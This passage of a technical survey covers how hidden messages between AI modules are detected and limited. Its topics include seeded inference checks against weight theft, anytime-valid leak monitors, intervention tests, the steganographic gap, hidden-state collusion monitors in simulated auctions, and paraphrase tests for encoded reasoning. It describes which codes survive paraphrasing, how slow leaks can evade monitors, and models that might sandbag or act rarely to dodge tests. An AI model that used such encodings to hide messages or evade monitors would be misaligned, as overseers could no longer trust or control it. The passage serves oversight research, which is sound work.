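The program that chose the routes used only two fields in each report, the type of fault and its severity. Pandey and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of it that replaced every report with a standard string for its route, or with "REJECT" if the report was invalid. They call this a canonical interface. It allows only 17 messages, so each carries at most 4.1 bits. The program made the same decision from the original report and its replacement in all 57,344 comparisons.

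A correct route takes up most of those 4.1 bits and reveals nothing about the private bit, which was equally often 0 and 1 for each route. Only routing errors can reveal it. Suppose the sender chose wrong routes only when the bit was 1. Each error would then reveal the bit, and each correct route would be slight evidence for 0. Pandey and colleagues prove that, if a fraction ε of messages have the wrong route, the total leakage about the bit is at most

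2ε

bits per message, however the sender behaves. With the measured error rate of 1.40%, this is 0.028 bits. A separate bound shows that nobody can guess the bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time from one message.

Both bounds hold even if the sender and receiver share a key, because the proof depends only on how often the route is wrong and not on the code they use. A sender can therefore leak more only by making more mistakes, and an auditor who knows the correct routes can count them.

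If the private information is larger than a bit or unevenly distributed, a looser limit applies:

h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where K is the number of standard messages and h₂(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The first term covers when errors occur, and the second covers which wrong message the sender picks. For the routing test, this gives 0.163 bits.

The looser limit shows how much the hospital could gain from rounding its scores and checking them against trusted ones. With K = 2³² and an error in 1% of vectors, the limit is 0.40 bits per vector for everything in the record except the scores. If instead each of the eight scores is independently wrong 1% of the time, about 7.7% of vectors contain an error, and the limit is 2.9 bits. With errors in 30% of vectors, it is 10.5 bits. Medical concepts are harder to get exactly right than routes, and checking them may require a radiologist,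 so the hospital's guarantee would probably be much weaker than the routing system's.

The method also requires a receiver that needs only a short list of possible messages. Pandey and colleagues do not claim that it works for receivers that need free text.

### Recomputing the output from a known seed

A chatbot has to produce free text, but an auditor can remove most of its choice among equally plausible words. If a known seed determines the random numbers used to pick each token, an honest server has almost no choice over the output, and a verifier can rerun the model to check the text.

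*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the theft of a model's weights. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the server running the model and tries to hide the weights in ordinary responses to users. In its security game, the attacker's encoder receives n random bits and the seed, and writes a response. A warden who also has the seed either flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and an accomplice recovers all n bits from it. The defence is secure if the warden rarely flags honest responses and the attacker wins hardly more often than by guessing, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

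The main bound again comes from counting the responses the warden would accept. If there are M of them for a given seed, the attacker's chance of winning is at most M/2ⁿ, whatever code the attacker uses and even if the accomplice knows the seed. At each position in the text, the number of bits the attacker can convey is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens. One acceptable token allows 0 bits, and two allow 1 bit. Without a check, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow almost 17 bits.

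In practice, the same seed does not always give the same text. Computers round long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were uncertain for this reason. If each of these positions leaves two acceptable tokens, the attacker can send only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token on average. This stricter bound assumes that the accomplice lacks the seed and the server has little time to search for favourable responses. An attacker might also find prompts with more near-ties.

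They tested the method on 500 prompts with four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Checking a response takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process every position in one pass, typically at 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it token by token. The verifier can also check only a random sample of responses, provided the attacker cannot predict which ones. The trusted infrastructure is a larger burden, because the operator needs a verification server that the attacker has not compromised and tamper-evident logs of every input, output and seed. The guarantee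 also assumes that nothing leaks through other routes, such as the timing of responses.

Rinberg and colleagues say that the method does not protect against a model that leaks as part of its intended behaviour, which is a more basic limitation for two trained modules. If the hospital's sender learned to encode identifiers, the code is in its weights, and rerunning them reproduces the encoded vector exactly. Fixing the seed would prevent the sender from using random nonces, but a check for hidden content would need a reference independent of the sender, such as trusted values for the medical scores.

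### Slow leaks and repeated checks

An attacker can deviate so rarely that no single response looks suspicious. Combining many responses gives the warden more evidence, but testing the traffic repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this problem with a method that resembles a series of bets that the server is dishonest.

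Suppose honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch at most 10% of the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each response, it might multiply the score by 5.5 if there was a suspicious mismatch and by 0.5 otherwise. For an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a compromised server produced such mismatches in half of its responses, the score would typically pass 200 after about ten responses.

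By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, even if monitoring never stops. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and equipment stay similar to those used to estimate that rate.

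The researchers looked for mismatches where the top two tokens were not nearly tied, because rounding rarely causes these. Counting every mismatch would not work, since between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one. The researchers tested four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each setting.

| Compromised server | Hidden bits per token | Streams detected | Median responses before alarm |
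|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the seed, four models | 0.10–0.18 | 100% | 6–14 |
| Knows the seed, Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 85 |
| Knows the seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | No alarm |

No honest stream set off the monitor. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an alarm that went off at the first token in the most suspicious of Rinberg and colleagues' three categories. It missed every leak by a server without the seed and went off in nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had let the operator choose how to combine tokens, so this is evidence against that alarm, not against their capacity bound.

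At 0.03 bits per token, the undetected leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B is too slow to make stealing a large model practical, but a 128-bit identifier or encryption key would fit in about nine 500-token responses.

### Unique outputs and reverse firewalls

Cryptographers faced a similar problem after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies encryption software that someone has secretly replaced with a version whose output looks normal to users but reveals their messages to an eavesdropper. The replacement can leak a lot of information through ordinary encryption, because it can hide some in its choice of each random nonce.

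Their defence is encryption with unique outputs, in which only one encrypted text is valid for a given key, message and position in the sequence. The replaced program must then produce the correct text or one that fails to decrypt. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, pointed out that the original analysis assumed the replaced program never produces a text that fails. Allowing even very rare failures, which an eavesdropper could trigger with a chosen input, defeats the guarantee, and the failure can itself be a signal, as with the routing errors.

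Another approach keeps the randomness but doesn't let the sender choose it. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the reverse firewall in 2015. It sits between a possibly compromised machine and the network and rerandomises the machine's messages so that they still work but no longer reflect the machine's random choices. Pandey and colleagues compare their canonical interface to these firewalls and to the older idea of active wardens, which rewrite internet traffic to remove hidden content. The hospital could do something similar by replacing the trailing digits of every score with new random ones.

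### Small leaks can still do harm

Limits on individual messages add up. In the routing test, the looser limit of 0.163 bits per message allows seven messages about the same private fact to reveal more than one bit in total, so it cannot rule out that someone who kept them all knows the fact. At 8 bits per vector, the vectors from 16 visits by one patient could hold a 128-bit identifier. A receiver that keeps no memory between patients cannot combine the vectors this way, but anyone with access to stored copies can.

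*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to a problem that Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A program that processes a customer's confidential data and sends its owner a bill could hide some of the data in the exact amount, so even one message may be enough to leak data. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of such channels as far as possible without making the service useless. The total leak is then at most the capacity of each message times the number of messages.

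Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the capacity of a hidden channel does not by itself limit the harm. A single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If sender and receiver both understand which fact matters most, the sender can use the whole capacity to convey it. A capacity limit therefore limits the harm only if the sender does not select information strategically, the two sides have no shared understanding of what to send, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

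The unit of measurement also matters. A limit of 0.028 bits on a balanced yes-or-no fact would, by itself, still allow someone to guess the fact correctly almost 60% of the time. Pandey and colleagues separately prove a limit of 51.4% on guessing accuracy, which is much more informative for a person whose diagnosis is at stake.

Trained modules can concentrate on the most useful bit without a deliberate strategy, because training rewards whatever reduces prediction error. Instead of transmitting the identifier, the hospital's sender could memorise which identifiers belonged to patients who came back, look up each new record, and send the receiver one bit indicating whether it matched. A cap of 8 or 32 bits would leave ample room for that bit. Checking the rounded scores against trusted values would leave much less room, but only if the sender's scores were rarely wrong.

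## Can interventions reveal a channel that observation cannot?

An auditor who can't narrow the interface enough can still experiment on the modules. Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the identifier in recorded vectors, but a vector can still change when the identifier changes, and the receiver can still act on what it decodes.

### Changing only the secret

The simplest experiment is to run the sender twice on the same patient record, with the same random seed but different identifiers. If the vectors differ, the identifier caused the difference.

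Changing the secret and comparing the outputs can reveal a keyed encoding only if the auditor controls the seed. Suppose the auditor runs the sender 1,000 times with one identifier and 1,000 times with another, but lets it draw a fresh nonce each time. No efficient test can then tell the two groups of vectors apart, because the encryption protects even secrets that the auditor chose.

With a fixed seed, both runs use the same nonce and therefore the same mask. In the earlier example, the mask 1011 turned 0110 into 1101. If the auditor changes the identifier's first bit, so that it begins 1110, the encrypted digits begin 0101. Only the first encrypted digit changes, and the auditor can see from this one pair of runs a dependence that a million recorded pairs would not reveal.

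The auditor should first run the sender twice with the same input and seed. If the two vectors it produces differ, the sender has a source of randomness that the seed does not control, or the computer's rounding varies between runs.

If the sender only signals whether an identifier is on a memorised list of patients who came back, two newly generated identifiers will produce the same vector. The auditor therefore has to use real patients' identifiers, including some from patients who came back and some from patients who did not.

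A random identifier suits this test unusually well because any identifier could belong to any new patient. If the secret were a patient's age, changing only the age might produce a record of a ninety-year-old with a teenager's test results. The sender's response to that record would be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

If changing the identifier leaves the vector the same for 300 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95% confident that this change affects the vector for fewer than 1% of records, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A failed probe supports no such conclusion, because the vector may encode the identifier with a key. Even with a key, the vector must change with the identifier to carry information about it, so a key cannot defeat this test.

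### What a changed vector leaves open

A change in the vector does not show how much information the receiver gets. A sender could reduce the identifier to one bit and use it to choose between two random-looking strings. Flipping that bit would change about half of the vector's 224 spare digits, but the receiver would learn only one bit.

The auditor can partly solve this problem by trying many identifiers with the same record and seed, and counting the different vectors. If only two appear, the sender is probably conveying at most one bit. Encryption does not affect the count. But if 10,000 identifiers produce 10,000 different vectors, the auditor can certify no more than about 34 bits, because of a limit that McAllester and Stratos proved. The differences might also be too small for any receiver to use.

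The test also does not show whether the change serves any purpose. The identifier might affect the vector only because the sender's layers mix all of their inputs. Researchers have seen a similar accident in networks that appeared to be communicating.

### Signalling without listening

Research on emergent communication studies how networks develop their own messages when they are trained together. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a network's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages a network receives change its behaviour. People often treat the two as one. The sender-side experiment can establish only signalling.

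Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play simple games. In each round, both networks saw two tables of payoffs and exchanged messages, and then each chose an action. When the payoffs changed from round to round, one network's messages began to predict its next action, which looked like useful communication.

The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages could no longer affect the receiver, but they still predicted the sender's actions about as well. In the smallest games, the mutual information between a network's message and its own action was 0.198, compared with 0.202 when the messages arrived unchanged.

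This happened because each network used the same layers to choose its action and its message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When the researchers gave the two tasks separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The other player had little reason to use the message, because it could already predict the action about as well from the payoff tables.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even very informative messages. So for the hospital, a dependence on the identifier could be an accident of the sender's design. The auditor has to experiment on the receiver to find out whether the identifier affects what the receiver does.

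### Replacing the message

The auditor can replace the receiver's vector with one of several alternatives and see whether the receiver's prediction changes. The key does not protect the channel from this test, because the receiver does the decoding.

| Replacement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same record's vector with another identifier | Changes only what depends on the identifier | Requires control of the sender and its seed |
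| Another patient's vector | Requires only recorded vectors | Changes the medical scores too |
| A neutral vector, such as an average | Gives every patient the same comparison | May not resemble any real vector |
| Zeros, or no vector | Is the simplest to arrange | May disrupt the receiver by itself |

Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on tests that replace messages with zeros. Networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so performance can drop even if the original messages contained nothing useful.

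Yang and colleagues found the opposite problem in language models that pass each other vectors. The vectors had a large effect on the receiving model, but mainly by disrupting it. A team of agents using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 64.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the vectors and 81.6% without them. On one programming benchmark, the vectors reduced accuracy from 82% to 30%, largely because the agents produced more invalid code. Removing a step that converted the vectors into inputs for the model restored most of the lost performance.

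The auditor should therefore check whether the prediction follows the secret, not just whether it changes. In the hospital, the auditor could run the sender on one record with two identifiers, one from a patient who came back last time and one from a patient who did not, then pass both vectors to the receiver. If the first identifier produces a higher predicted risk for 90 of 100 records, chance is not a realistic explanation. The receiver is using something about the identifier, even if the auditor cannot read the code.

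Averaging over situations can hide a message's effect on an action. Suppose there are two equally common messages and two possible actions. In half of all situations, the first message leads to action A and the second to B. In the other half, the pairing is reversed. Over all situations, each message comes before each action equally often, so the mutual information between message and action is 0 bits. Within any one situation, however, the message determines the action, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

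Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. To compute it, they vary the message while holding the situation fixed, calculate the mutual information between message and action, and then average over situations. The measure was within 2% of its no-influence value 89% of the time in their smallest games and 99.9% of the time in their largest. The hospital's auditor should likewise compare predictions record by record and average the sizes of the changes, so that increases and decreases do not cancel out.

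### Comparing the receiver with a model that lacks the code

A message can affect a receiver for legitimate reasons. The hospital's vector is supposed to improve predictions, so an auditor who can only replace whole vectors will see an effect even if nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues separate ordinary from hidden content by comparing the receiver with a trusted model that doesn't have the code, and the steganographic gap quantifies this comparison.

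The auditor first chooses a task and a score, such as accuracy. For each model, the gain from the message is its best score with the message minus its best score without it. The gap is then

receiver's gain − comparison model's gain.

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain. It measures the share of the message's benefit that only the receiver gets. Suppose the vector raises the receiver's accuracy on returning patients from 50% to 90% and the comparison model's from 50% to 70%. The gains are 40 and 20 points, so the gap is 20 points and the normalised gap is 0.5.

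Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure with a simulated code. They had a language model write out its reasoning on maths and general-knowledge questions, then enciphered some of the words by shifting each letter thirteen places in the alphabet. The receiver always got the original text, while the comparison model got the enciphered version. When both were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. The test shows that the measure responds to missing information, but it did not require the receiver to decode anything.

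In a more realistic test, researchers trained models to track a coin through a series of flips using codewords, such as "Sun" for heads. One model learned two codewords, and another learned those two and two more.

| Receiver's codewords | Comparison model's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Four | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the comparison model lacks two of the receiver's codewords, but the gaps are very different. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap, because it can't be calculated from the size of a codebook. Letting the comparison model reason for longer reduced the gap, because it sometimes inferred what the codewords meant.

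### When the gap is zero or negative

A weak comparison model can make the gap negative. In the cipher test, a smaller model gained more than the receiver when few words were enciphered, because it started out worse at the questions. A hidden message could therefore go unnoticed if the comparison model benefits more from the ordinary content than the receiver does.

The results for a public code are more complicated than a gap near zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then use the summaries to decide on them. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the model could not mention. It learned to write favourably about Welsh applicants and unfavourably about English ones. Any capable model can recognise tone, so the researchers did not expect the receiver to have an advantage.

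The normalised gap was −1.00 when the task was to predict the loan decision. The trained model and the comparison model both reached 88% accuracy with the summary, but the comparison model started lower and so gained twice as much. When the task was to identify the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything and the gap was 0.00. Yet the trained model had clearly learned to vary its summaries by nationality. Changing only the nationality in an application and comparing the summaries should reveal this dependence, which the gap did not.

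Information can therefore leak even when the gap is zero. If the hospital's sender copied the identifier openly into the trailing digits, a comparison model trained on the vectors could learn to use it too, and the gap might disappear. An auditor needs to run probes for readable leaks as well as measure the gap to find private ones.

Underestimating either model's ability also distorts the result. If the comparison model performs below its potential, the auditor may infer hidden information from the gap when there is none. If the receiver underperforms, the auditor can miss hidden information. A language model that recognises the test might do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to hide, because the receiver would have to match the performance of the comparison model, which the auditor can keep secret.

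The method requires three conditions:

- The auditor can intercept the message and replay it to both models.
- The auditor can test their responses safely, without irreversible consequences.
- The hidden content affects performance before the test ends.

The hospital meets all three. Its vectors can go to either model, nobody has to act on the test predictions, and the receiver makes its prediction immediately.

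Choosing the task is harder. Adding tasks improves the audit, but Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list is enough in general. For any list, a sender could encrypt a random bit that is unrelated to every task on it. The receiver would recover the bit but gain no advantage on those tasks, even though the bit could be decisive for another task.

### Messages passed as hidden states

When language models pass each other hidden states (the vectors they compute internally), a person who reads only the transcript does not see the message. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such messages and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders had instructions to cooperate secretly to keep prices low.

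The monitor learns only from honest messages and has three stages. The first measures how unusual a hidden state is for its context. The second compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid with those in a matching auction where the researchers blocked the message, or replaced it with a neutral one if no blocked version was available. The third looks for internal features that are rare in honest messages, mainly to help people interpret an alarm.

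Kaur and colleagues report results as AUROC, as Rose and colleagues do for their detectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.993 when the two bidders came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families. Within families, the three stages alone averaged only 0.758, 0.814 and 0.781. The comparison with a blocked message scored 0.994 for Mistral-7B but 0.735 for two of the other three models, so intervention alone was not reliable.

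These figures do not measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages in particular, because the colluding cases also included auctions in which the bidders colluded in ordinary text and the hidden state was neutral. When the hidden state did carry a signal, it was always the same code, which the researchers had optimised to produce low bids. They also told the receiver to expect a private message and infer the strategy behind it. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that this tests a controlled attack, not a code that models developed themselves.

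The order of the stages would also make well-hidden messages hard to detect. A message can trigger a full alarm only if its hidden state is more unusual than 95% of honest ones. If an encoding leaves the carrier distribution unchanged, about 95% of its messages will not be flagged at this first stage, whatever they do to the receiver. Kaur and colleagues also tried combining the three scores without a cut-off, but the average within families fell to 0.824. An auditor who suspects this kind of encoding should compare the receiver's behaviour with and without every message, including those that look normal.

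### Paraphrasing a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, or scratchpad, is a message from the model to itself. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, could learn to put information there that helps it but means nothing to a reader. Anthropic tests for this by changing the wording:

1. Researchers collect scratchpads that led to correct answers, and another model paraphrases them.
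2. They train one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the original scratchpads and another copy on the paraphrases.
3. They compare the two copies on new problems. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the rewording may have removed useful hidden information.

*Evidence from distilling paraphrases* describes an early version of the test, which used 10,000 correct maths scratchpads from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on paraphrases did not reduce performance. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic got the same result for that model.

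Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, includes the test again. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that card, training on the originals and on the paraphrases gave nearly identical results, with about 86.4% of maths problems solved at the first attempt.

Three later system cards do not list the test in their tables of contents, although the question has become more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The other two are the July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The latter describes its model as one of the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

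Anwar and colleagues argue that neither outcome of the test is easy to interpret. They taught a language model six ways to encode an applicant's nationality in a loan summary, then had another model paraphrase the summaries under two sets of instructions. One set, adapted from Anthropic's, produced light rewriting. The other was to remove every possible hidden signal. With the original summaries, the receiver always made the right loan decision.

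| What encoded the nationality | Accuracy after light rewriting | Accuracy after heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or lowercase headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical style, with invented concerns | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

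Light rewriting removed only one of the six codes. Heavy rewriting disrupted all four that relied on formatting or wording but had little or no effect on the two that relied on meaning. A good paraphrase has to preserve meaning, so it also preserves any code that relies on meaning. Even the receiver's 38% accuracy doesn't prove that a code was removed, because reversing its answers would make it right 62% of the time.

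If the two copies perform equally well, the original scratchpads may have contained no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing. The scratchpads may also have contained a strong keyed code that neither copy could use, in which case paraphrasing it away would not change their performance. The copies start from a model that never learned the key, and gradient descent would have great difficulty finding it from 10,000 scratchpads.

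A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing can damage the ordinary content. Heavy rewriting changed important facts in about 16% of the summaries. In one, annual expenses became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. On summaries without any hidden code, a separate model's accuracy in rejecting loans fell from 67% to 59% after heavy rewriting, while its accuracy in accepting loans rose slightly.

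These experiments show that the test can fail, not that Claude's reasoning contains a code. The researchers planted the codes, and codes that arise in training might be easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more freedom in wording and emphasis than maths solutions.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points. Two of the gaps were unusually large, but one of those was partly an error, because the comparison model had trained on short lists and did badly on long, analytical summaries. When the researchers let it rewrite the summaries in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which removed much of the gap. The comparison also favoured finding a gap because the researchers already knew that the hidden information affected loan decisions.

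### Receivers that act rarely, late or in code

All the receiver-side tests depend on the receiver responding in a way the auditor can observe. If the receiver decodes only one message in a million, the auditor would need to test about three million messages for a 95% chance of including one that the receiver decodes.

The auditor could compare the receiver's responses to the real message and to a replacement every time the system runs, rather than only on a sample of runs. This would roughly double the computation needed to run the receiver. It would catch a rare response when it happened, and the system could hold back the prediction until the comparison was complete. The problem is harder with language-model agents, which may recognise a test and wait. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both list tests of whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely, which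 they include among the abilities that could help it evade safeguards.

A receiver with a memory could also decode a message now and use it months later. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards the message. Lowe and colleagues' definition requires an effect on behaviour. The survey's broader definition is more useful here because the auditor needs to know what the receiver has taken in before the receiver acts on it.

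The hospital's receiver keeps no memory between patients, so it cannot delay its response in this way. If it had a memory, the auditor could start two copies from the same state and give them vectors that differ only because of the identifier. If their memories were identical afterwards, the identifier could not influence later decisions through memory. If the memories differed, that would show that the identifier had affected what the receiver stored, but not whether the receiver would ever use it.

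A message can also be useless until the receiver gets a second piece of information. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the sender wants to convey a bit Y but encrypts Y XOR W, where W is a random bit that the receiver gets only in normal use. During a test without W, the receiver decodes a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y is, so the message does not improve its performance. Once the receiver has W, it combines the two bits and recovers Y exactly. An audit therefore has to reproduce everything the receiver will have access to, which may be impossible if the receiver is an agent that can browse the web.

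Finally, the receiver might encode the identifier in its own output. It could predict a risk of 37.12% for one identifier and 37.18% for another, with the last digits carrying part of a message to a later module. Both predictions are equally accurate for practical purposes, so a test based on accuracy would miss the difference. An exact comparison of the two outputs would detect it, as long as the auditor also fixed any randomness in the receiver.

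The auditor would then face the original problem again, with the receiver as the possible sender. The changed digits might be a message or an accident, so the auditor would have to repeat the replacement test on whatever reads the predictions next. A doctor who sees only a risk rounded to the nearest ten per cent never sees the last digits, but if the hospital also stores the full number for another model to train on, the auditor has to test that model as well.
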